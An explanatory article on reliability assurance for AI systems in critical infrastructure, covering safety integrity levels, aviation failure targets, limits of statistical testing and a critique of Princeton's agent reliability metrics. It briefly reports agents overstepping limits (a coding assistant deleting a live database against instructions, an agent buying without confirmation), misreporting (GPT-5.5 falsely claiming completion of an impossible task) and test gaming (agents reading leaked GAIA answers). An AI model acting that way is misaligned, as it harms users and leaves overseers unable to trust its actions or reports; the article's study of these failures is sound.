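# Reliability assurance and capability classification for AI systems in critical applications

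## What it takes to rely on AI where failure does serious harm

Reliability assurance for AI systems means showing, with evidence that outsiders can examine, that an AI system will behave acceptably in a particular use. It matters most in critical applications, where failure can cause death, serious injury, major damage or the loss of an essential service. Examples include reading chest X-rays in a hospital and balancing the load on a power grid. Capability classification is a separate activity that grades AI systems, usually by what they can do. Related schemes grade them by how much they may decide alone or how much harm their failure could cause. A deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use and answers for the result, deals with both assurance and classification when deciding whether to rely on a system.

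The systems range from narrow machine-learning components, which do one job such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, to general-purpose agents built on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and carry out multi-step tasks. The methods for judging them come mostly from industries that were controlling dangerous machinery long before machine learning.

### The vocabulary of safety

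A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a pan of oil left on a lit hob. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so the pan is a greater risk when a family is asleep upstairs than when the house is empty.

A failure occurs when something no longer functions as intended. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, includes both loss of function and malfunction, so a smoke alarm has failed if it stays silent in smoke or goes off because of shower steam. The guidance distinguishes failures from errors, which are mistakes people make, for instance in design or maintenance, and which may cause failures later. Putting the alarm's battery in backwards is an error that can cause the alarm to fail in a fire. For AI, failure has to be defined slightly more broadly, as not doing what the system's use requires, because a model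 can give a disastrous answer while every part of it runs exactly as built.

Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification, while validation checks that they built the right system for its purpose. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) draws the same distinction. A smoke alarm that sounds at the specified density of smoke passes verification, but the same working alarm fails validation in a deaf tenant's bedroom.

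Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. For example, a landlord who says the fire alarms are fine is only giving an opinion. If the landlord also provides the product certificates, a dated log of monthly tests and a plan showing where each alarm is, a fire officer can check them for gaps.

### How conventional safety engineering works

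The National Academies describe a sequence in which engineers first identify hazards, estimate how likely and how serious they are, devise safeguards, and turn those into written safety requirements. They then build the system, verify and validate it, and monitor it in service. Some sectors add formal certification. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, is based on the premise that risk never reaches zero, so engineers have to reduce it to a level that people have agreed to tolerate.

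The unit of analysis is the safety function, an action that prevents a hazard or brings the equipment to a safe state once the hazard has begun. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes how engineers work from the hazard to the reliability that this function needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level control on a tank of flammable liquid sticks once in ten years, and that the tank then overflows unless something intervenes. The company and its regulator will tolerate an overflow once in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve may therefore miss at most one in 500 of the occasions on which it has to act:

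(1/5,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 1/500 = 0.002 per demand

A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act. IEC 61508 groups probabilities of failure on demand into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level specifies how rarely a safety function may fail and how rigorously engineers must develop it. A probability of 0.002 falls in SIL 2.

| Level | Functions needed once a year or less: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Functions needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
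|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs explains the middle column as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands for SIL 1 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. The upper hourly limit for SIL 3 amounts to one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running. Which column applies depends on the function, not the device. For example, an airbag controller runs whenever the car does, but most cars never need to fire the airbag.

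These bands belong to the 2010 edition of the standard. A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the first part.

People can be part of a safety function too. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will typically fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and on one in a hundred at best. If an alarm and an operator provide a safeguard before the tank's shut-off valve, the valve needs to work only 49 times in 50, which is SIL 1. This holds only if the two safeguards are independent. If the same sensor feeds both the alarm and the valve, a blockage in it will cause both to miss an overflow. The FAA, by contrast, does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors at all.

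A SIL sets requirements for how a system is developed as well as a numerical target. Hardware wears out at random, and a spare part or a second channel protects against that. But a design mistake causes the same failure in every copy of the product whenever the triggering circumstances recur. To guard against these systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes working methods, including structured specification, review and testing, which become stricter as the level rises. Software does not wear out, so its assurance depends almost entirely on how people developed it.

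### One in a billion

Civil aviation has the best-known figure of this kind. The FAA ties the allowed probability of a failure condition to its severity. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous condition, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, may occur at most around once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic condition, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, may occur at most on the order of once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

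The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore set a limit of one accident in 10 million hours for all such faults together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

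The billion-hour figure sets the maximum acceptable rate for each catastrophic failure condition. It does not mean that an airliner suffers one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and the FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals. Meeting the figure is also not enough. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is calculated to be, and the calculations only supplement engineering judgement.

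Engineers reach such figures largely by designing systems that fail only when several parts fail together. Two independent channels that each fail once in about 30,000 hours will both fail in the same hour roughly once in a billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

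The FAA also accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. It then relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where failure would be worse.

### Where learned systems upset the method

All of this assumes that engineers can state what a system should do and trace that intention into the finished product. In machine learning, however, a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator, describes the consequences for assurance.

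**No specification covers every input.** A designer can state the pressure at which a relief valve must open, but nobody can state which arrangements of pixels contain a person. Adelard observes that a designer who could write such a rule would probably not need AI for the task. In practice, the training examples become the specification, and they are always incomplete. Without a full definition of correct output, an assessor cannot list every way the output could be wrong, which weakens the hazard analysis from the start. The problem is worse for language models. One of the nuclear uses Adelard lists is summarising plant data for operators. A good summary can take countless forms, and no rule separates all of them from a plausible summary that omits an important reading.

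**Reviewers cannot read a trained model as they read code.** In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines that carry it out, and a programmer can usually fix a fault without changing the rest of the program. In a trained model, no line of code carries out a requirement such as "stop when a child steps out". Developers correct a mistake by changing the data or the model and training again. This alters the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well, so they have to start testing again from the beginning. Adelard concludes that eliminating every error is effectively impossible.

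This weakens both parts of the British nuclear industry's approach to computer-based systems. The first part is evidence of excellent production, from specification to commissioning, but good practice for machine learning is still unsettled, and following it may not prevent faults. The second is independent examination of the finished product, which for a trained model is mostly limited to black-box testing.

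An AI model's errors are systematic in principle, since particular inputs provoke them. But no one can say in advance which inputs those are, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the errors as random and give them a failure rate. That working assumption is reasonable, but it can mislead about the value of redundancy. Two copies of a model share their blind spots, so a second copy adds little of the protection that a second, independent channel gives an aircraft.

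**Behaviour depends on data.** The National Academies describe a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Snow was a useful clue in its training pictures, and relying on it would have improved the classifier's score on a test with similar pictures. They also describe medical imaging systems, trained at a university hospital, whose error rates rise when the same software is used at hospitals with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Such a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it encounters in use is called distribution shift.

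Testing an AI model on more inputs gives only limited assurance that it is reliable. An engineer who tests a valve at two pressures can usually assume that its behaviour at any pressure between them will fall between the two results. Adelard points out that a model's output may instead jump between neighbouring inputs, so a pass on two similar images guarantees little about a third, and there are far too many possible images to test them all.

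Trained models differ from ordinary software in degree, since nobody can exhaustively test a modern flight-control system either. But assessors of a flight-control system can rely on documents that trace how its intended behaviour became code, and most of that record is missing for a trained model. Adelard does not rule out AI at nuclear sites. It recommends analysing the whole system around the model before the model itself, and notes that many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where staff may be able to check an output before anyone acts on it.

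### AI is already in the infrastructure

Operators are adopting AI while these problems remain open. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities use AI to balance loads and spot anomalies on the grid, and transport systems use it to coordinate traffic. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* reports that private companies own or run about 80 per cent of US critical infrastructure, and that their uses of AI include dashboards that supplement industrial control systems, real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions.

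Pendleton and colleagues compare the current adoption of AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison warns that making a technology safe is expensive once an operator depends on it, though it does not measure how often AI fails in a control room. The consequences of failure also differ by sector. A failing model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, whereas a failing control system at a utility may cut off power or water. Pendleton and colleagues also expect people to have fewer chances to step in as AI displaces staff.

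A utility's mistakes do the most harm in emergencies, which are poorly represented in training data. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles when one failure sets off others and a crisis no longer fits the assumptions behind the AI's training. They propose limiting what the AI may do on its own.

Anyone deploying AI where failure does serious harm needs to know how often the system fails, under what conditions that failure rate holds, and how much the system should be allowed to do. The rate needs a unit, per demand or per hour, and a definition of failure that fits the use. It also needs to be reported with its conditions, or a hospital may rely on a rate that held only for another hospital's patients. How much freedom the system can have, which autonomy levels try to grade, depends on the failure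 rate, the conditions, and the harm a mistake would do. For example, if a power grid tool gives bad advice one time in a hundred, an engineer who checks each recommendation may still find it useful. But if the same tool opens circuit breakers by itself a hundred times a day, it will take one wrong switching action a day on average.

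## Reliability, and why capability does not guarantee it

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, for a stated time or number of demands, under stated conditions. For example, the power grid tool that gives bad advice one time in a hundred has a reliability of 0.99 per recommendation on the grid where its operator measured it.

Reliability also depends on the number of demands or the running time. An emergency generator that starts on 99 demands in 100 has a reliability of 0.99 for one start, but only about 0.90 (0.99¹⁰) for ten starts in a row. For equipment that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the reliability over t hours is e^(−λt). A pump that fails once in 1,000 hours on average therefore has a 90 per cent chance of running 100 hours without failing and a 37 per cent chance of running 1,000.

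### Capability, accuracy, robustness and safety

Capability is what a system can do, and a single success can be enough to show it. If a model identifies a rare lung disease on an X-ray once, it is capable of doing so, but the hospital still needs to know how often the model will miss the disease. A pocket calculator, by contrast, can do very little but almost never gets a sum wrong.

Average accuracy is the share of test cases a system gets right. It equals reliability per demand only if the test cases match real ones in kind and proportion, and if a correct answer on the test is also what the use requires. In a hypothetical example, a model reads 98 per cent of sharp X-rays correctly but only 70 per cent of blurry ones. Its accuracy is 96.6 per cent on a test set where one image in 20 is blurry, and 84 per cent on a ward where the portable machine blurs half the images.

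Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. The X-ray model lacks it, though a clinic that takes its images with one good machine and consistent technique might never notice.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A railway signal that develops a fault every week is unreliable, but it is safe if it turns red each time, because the trains stop. An infusion pump that delivers exactly the dose ordered is reliable, but it may kill the patient if the order is wrong.

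The definition of reliability is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, for three reasons that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so nobody can list the demands on it and say how common each one is. The conditions also drift as the surrounding software and its users change. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured aspects of behaviour that researchers can already observe, instead of calculating a probability of failure-free operation.

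### Two agents that both succeed nine times in ten

Two agents process prescriptions, each with an average accuracy of 90 per cent. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of prescriptions and always succeeds on the rest. Agent B has a one in ten chance of failing on any given prescription. A test that runs each prescription once cannot distinguish the two agents.

Repeated runs can show how reliable an agent is. Researchers score these runs with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k attempts.

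| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all eight attempts (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |
| Success on at least one of eight (pass@8) | 90% | more than 99.99% |

Agent B's 43 per cent is 0.9⁸. The agent's pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, which makes it look like the better agent. Pass@k is a sensible measure when someone can easily discard the failures, for example when a programmer runs automatic tests on eight versions of a piece of code. It is a poor measure when every attempt takes effect, as when a nurse gives the dose.

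Agent A's failures are easier to manage. If the pharmacy finds that they all involve handwritten prescriptions, it can send those to a pharmacist and leave the rest to the agent. This works only if staff can tell in advance which tenth of prescriptions the agent will get wrong. Agent B has no fixed group of difficult prescriptions to send to a pharmacist. However, a majority vote over three independent runs of Agent B would be right 97 per cent of the time, while voting would not improve Agent A's results.

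### Small errors over long tasks

Agents usually work in many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a task needs 100 independent steps to go right, and each succeeds with a probability of 0.99, the task succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To complete nine in ten such tasks, the agent could make only one error in about 950 steps.

TinyFish's *The exponent borrows two things nobody has measured*, from a software company's newsletter, calls this arithmetic directionally right but objects that it needs a single success rate per step, which the evidence has not supplied. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and they often are not:

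- **Errors can cluster.** Suppose an agent misreads the task in one run out of 100 and then gets every step wrong, while the other 99 runs are perfect. The success rate per step is still 99 per cent, but so is the success rate for whole tasks.
- **Some tasks are harder than others.** If half the tasks never cause an error and steps in the other half succeed 98 per cent of the time, the average per step is again 99 per cent. About 57 per cent of tasks succeed.
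- **An agent may repair its mistakes.** If it catches and corrects nine errors in ten, about 90 per cent of tasks succeed.
- **Long runs may themselves cause errors.** If the success rate per step falls from 99 to 98 per cent halfway through, only 22 per cent of tasks succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which got worse over the course of a session. After its launch in 2023, it invented facts and became argumentative in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. An engineer who had tested only short conversations would have seen little of this, so the safest estimate of reliability comes from running whole tasks at their real length. Capability measures do not provide this estimate. For example, the time horizons published by the evaluator METR give the length of task that a model completes half the time, which does not show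 how long a task it completes almost every time.

### How the Princeton group measures reliability

The Princeton study began with failures by agents that had seemed capable enough to release. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, the Princeton team wrote that benchmark evaluations measure capability almost exclusively.

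Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way when a task is repeated. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, and predictability means that the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety here means only that failures do limited harm. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

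| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen-Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
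| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tools ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
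| | Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high |

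The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that an agent works 85 per cent of the time. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action metrics sharing the weight for actions. For predictability, the overall score uses only the Brier score.

**Outcome consistency.** When each run can only succeed or fail, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of runs that succeed. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. The consistency score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. This formula replaces a faulty one in the preprint, after four outside readers independently spotted the error.

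The preprint's version divided by p(1 − p) instead of 0.25, and its variance estimate was 5/4 of the actual variance of the five observed runs. The ratio was therefore 1.25 whenever the runs included both successes and failures. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the formula then gave a negative number, which the software replaced with 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs thus got the same score as one that succeeded in three.

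The formula gives full marks for a task that an agent fails every time. Agent A, which always fails the same tenth of tasks, would score 1, and Agent B would score 0.64 over a large number of runs. On the dashboard, the least accurate model solves 16.7 per cent of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, above the 0.71 of OpenAI's far more accurate GPT-5.5. Using only a few runs also inflates the score of an erratic agent. One that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but would average 0.2 over five runs.

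**Calibration and discrimination.** Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how reliably the agent gives its successes higher confidence than its failures, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 per cent of tasks. The first reports 70 per cent confidence on every task, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the failures. The second reports 95 per cent on its successes and 90 per cent on its failures. It is overconfident, but a deployer who sent every task below 92 per cent to a person would catch every failure.

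The Brier score combines both properties, but not always in the way a deployer would want. In this example, the agent whose confidence never varies scores 0.79, and the one whose failures are easy to catch scores about 0.76.

**Safety.** The group reports safety separately because averaging it with the other scores could hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, so a system can score high while still breaking rules. On one of the two tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety but broke a rule in about 6 per cent of tasks, with an average severity somewhat above medium.

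### The tests

The group used two existing benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90 per cent of them right. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

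The protocol was to run every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Some variation remains even then, for example from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The researchers note that deployers who use a higher temperature may get less consistent results.

They then changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task in five ways, including the typing errors, abbreviations and missing capitals typical of real users. The test software also changed the format of data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. To test how agents cope with technical faults, it made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent, through timeouts, server errors and other common problems.

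After finishing a task, each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and graded how serious the violations were.

### The results

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy on Princeton's dashboard ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both have a reliability of 0.84, though their accuracies are 71.1 and 79.1 per cent respectively. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 appear to have the highest reliability scores, 0.87 and 0.86, with accuracies between 74 and 80 per cent.

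The listing for Google's models in Princeton's *Provider* series and the GPT-5.5 entry in Princeton's *Agent* series separate the two benchmarks:

| Model | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: reliability | τ-bench: accuracy | τ-bench: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
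| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

The newer Gemini models improved on both measures, as did GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had an accuracy of 60.3 per cent and a reliability of 0.81 on that benchmark, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, however, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than the models before them.

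Consistency has improved least. Each of the 15 models averages between 0.69 and 0.84 across the two benchmarks, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents are also more consistent in which actions they choose than in the order they take them. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81 for the mix of actions and 0.61 for their sequence. This variation in order makes its work harder to audit, even when the answer is right.

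Agents cope well with technical faults and changed formats, with scores near 1 for most models. Rewording the instructions hurts performance more, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA is more sensitive because a slightly different reading can lead an agent to a different web search, and the error then grows, whereas a reworded request in τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid actions.

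Calibration has improved more than discrimination. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model answers many more questions correctly, but its confidence is a worse guide to which answers are wrong. On τ-bench, however, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Newer models also break fewer rules overall, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

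### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The group concludes that gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. Whether a gain counts as small depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the error rate on τ-bench fell from 41 to 19 per cent, and the shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell from 0.28 to 0.14. Both roughly halved, so reliability kept pace in proportional terms. Reliability did lag on GAIA, where the error rate halved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro but the reliability shortfall fell only from 0.22 to 0.18.

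The metrics distort the comparison in both directions. Robustness makes up a third of the total and was already near its maximum in several early models, leaving little room for progress. The fault test is also milder than the 20 per cent fault rate would imply. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent, before passing on an error, so an agent receives an error on only about one call in 50 (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02).

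Predictability, by contrast, can rise without any improvement in an agent's judgement of its own work. If an agent reports complete confidence every time, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 80.8 per cent, a Brier score of 0.82 and a discrimination of 0.52, barely above chance. The group intended its metrics to be independent of accuracy, but predictability is not, so some of the measured gain in reliability is a gain in accuracy.

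**Small task sets.** With 26 tasks in τ-bench, one task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but the published τ-bench scores fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that figure. With three runs per task, its outcome consistency of 0.829 means that five tasks had mixed results, compared with six for GPT-5.2, so the apparent progress in outcome consistency between the two models comes from a single task. The same scores imply that GPT-5.5 solved 23 or 24 of the tasks at least once, but only 18 or 19 in all three runs.

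**Leaked answers and faulty marking.** Agents taking the GAIA test could find the correct answers in a file stored next to the questions, and many went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. File names also showed agents which test they were taking. Princeton closed these routes for the final version and repaired a fault that had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet. Wrong answer keys distort reliability scores as well as accuracy, since an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration score on τ-bench is 0.56 on the original tasks and 0.77 on the 26 checked ones.

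**Self-reported confidence and an AI judge.** A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, praised the framework but objected that self-reported confidence is poorly calibrated and changes with the wording of the question. It also objected that the reliability of the AI model grading the harm is unknown. The paper replies that most customers of the leading models cannot see the models' internal probabilities, so they have to ask the model how confident it is. This justifies measuring self-reported confidence, though an agent that scores poorly might still do better with another way of estimating confidence. The paper concedes the objection about the AI judge and includes plans for human checks.

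Other evidence also suggests that an agent's account of its own work needs checking. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in a test by the safety evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. On a separate test of expert knowledge, when GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86 per cent of the time instead of declining or getting the answer partly right, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

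**Arbitrary weights.** PREreview also criticised the equal weights, since a bank may care far more about rule-breaking than about variable running costs, and asked whether correlated metrics count the same property twice. The paper suggests that deployers choose their own weights. This choice affects the ranking less than one might expect, since dropping robustness leaves the same six models on top, though it widens the gap between the best and worst scores from 0.18 to about 0.25. The choice of weights would matter a great deal to a deployer who needed one particular property, such as discrimination.

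Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *New Paper*, an essay on their preprint, that extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years. They do not expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. They also consider the objection that agents may become so accurate that it no longer matters how they fail. For autonomous work with high stakes, they think this would require an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and early in 2026 they did not believe that agents based on language models were on track to reach it. Both judgements are about the future, and two years of scores are not enough to confirm or refute them.

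The argument does not depend on the trend. A perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, but two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do.

*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a later study by Toloka, also found a gap between solving a task sometimes and solving it every time. Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran 18 models five times each on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 came first, solving 52 per cent of the tasks on all five runs and about 60 per cent on the most generous scoring. About 40 per cent of the tasks therefore counted as failures on any scoring, so inconsistency explains only part of its shortfall. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36 per cent on all five runs. These figures describe Toloka's tasks and are not comparable with Princeton's scores,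 but both sets of results come from repeated runs, which most benchmarks still omit.

The developers of all these models have since released better ones. The newest model in the Princeton study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, and the group had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final version. A deployer considering a newer model has to repeat the measurements, preferably on its own tasks, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. Five runs per task are enough to show that an agent is erratic, but far too few to show that it meets the very low failure rates critical applications require.

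## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five may still fail almost half the time. If its failure probability were 45 per cent, it would have a one in 20 chance of five straight successes (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). More consecutive successes rule out lower failure rates, and the same calculation gives how many are needed to support a given claim.

### The rule of three

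Suppose that a system fails on each demand with probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. The probability that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run of n demands would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It also works for continuous operation, where t hours without a failure give an upper limit of 3/t failures per hour.

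| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One in 100 demands | 299 demands |
| One in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands |
| One in a million demands | About 3 million demands |
| One in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

The shut-off valve that may miss one overflow in 500 would need about 1,500 clean trials, which a test rig could manage.

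At 95 per cent confidence, a system exactly at the claimed limit would pass the test one time in 20. If a company tested 20 such systems and published only the test that one of them passed, the result would be worthless. Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails once in 30,000 demands is three times better than a claim of one in 10,000, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the 30,000 demands that the claim requires without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times better than the claim.

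A test can still support the claim after one failure, but it has to be longer. With one failure in n demands, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to 6.3/n. A tester who sees one failure therefore needs about 47,000 demands in total to support a failure rate of one in 10,000.

### Why testing alone cannot support one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic case against proving extreme reliability by testing: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini.

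Butler and Finelli treat software failures as random in practice. A program may always give the same output for the same input, but its inputs arrive unpredictably. If K inputs arrive each hour and each has probability p of triggering a fault, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−Kpt). Ordinary reliability statistics therefore apply to software.

Their next premise is that a tester who watches only inputs and outputs has to wait for failures to happen. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years on average to see that failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

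Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward does not remove the need for long testing. Common bugs show up before rare ones, so each improvement takes longer than the last. Butler and Finelli projected the trend for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

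Redundancy doesn't remove the need for this testing either, because separately written versions of a program can't be assumed to fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails on one execution in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

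Testing cannot establish independence at the required level either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, although joint failures are a thousand times more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

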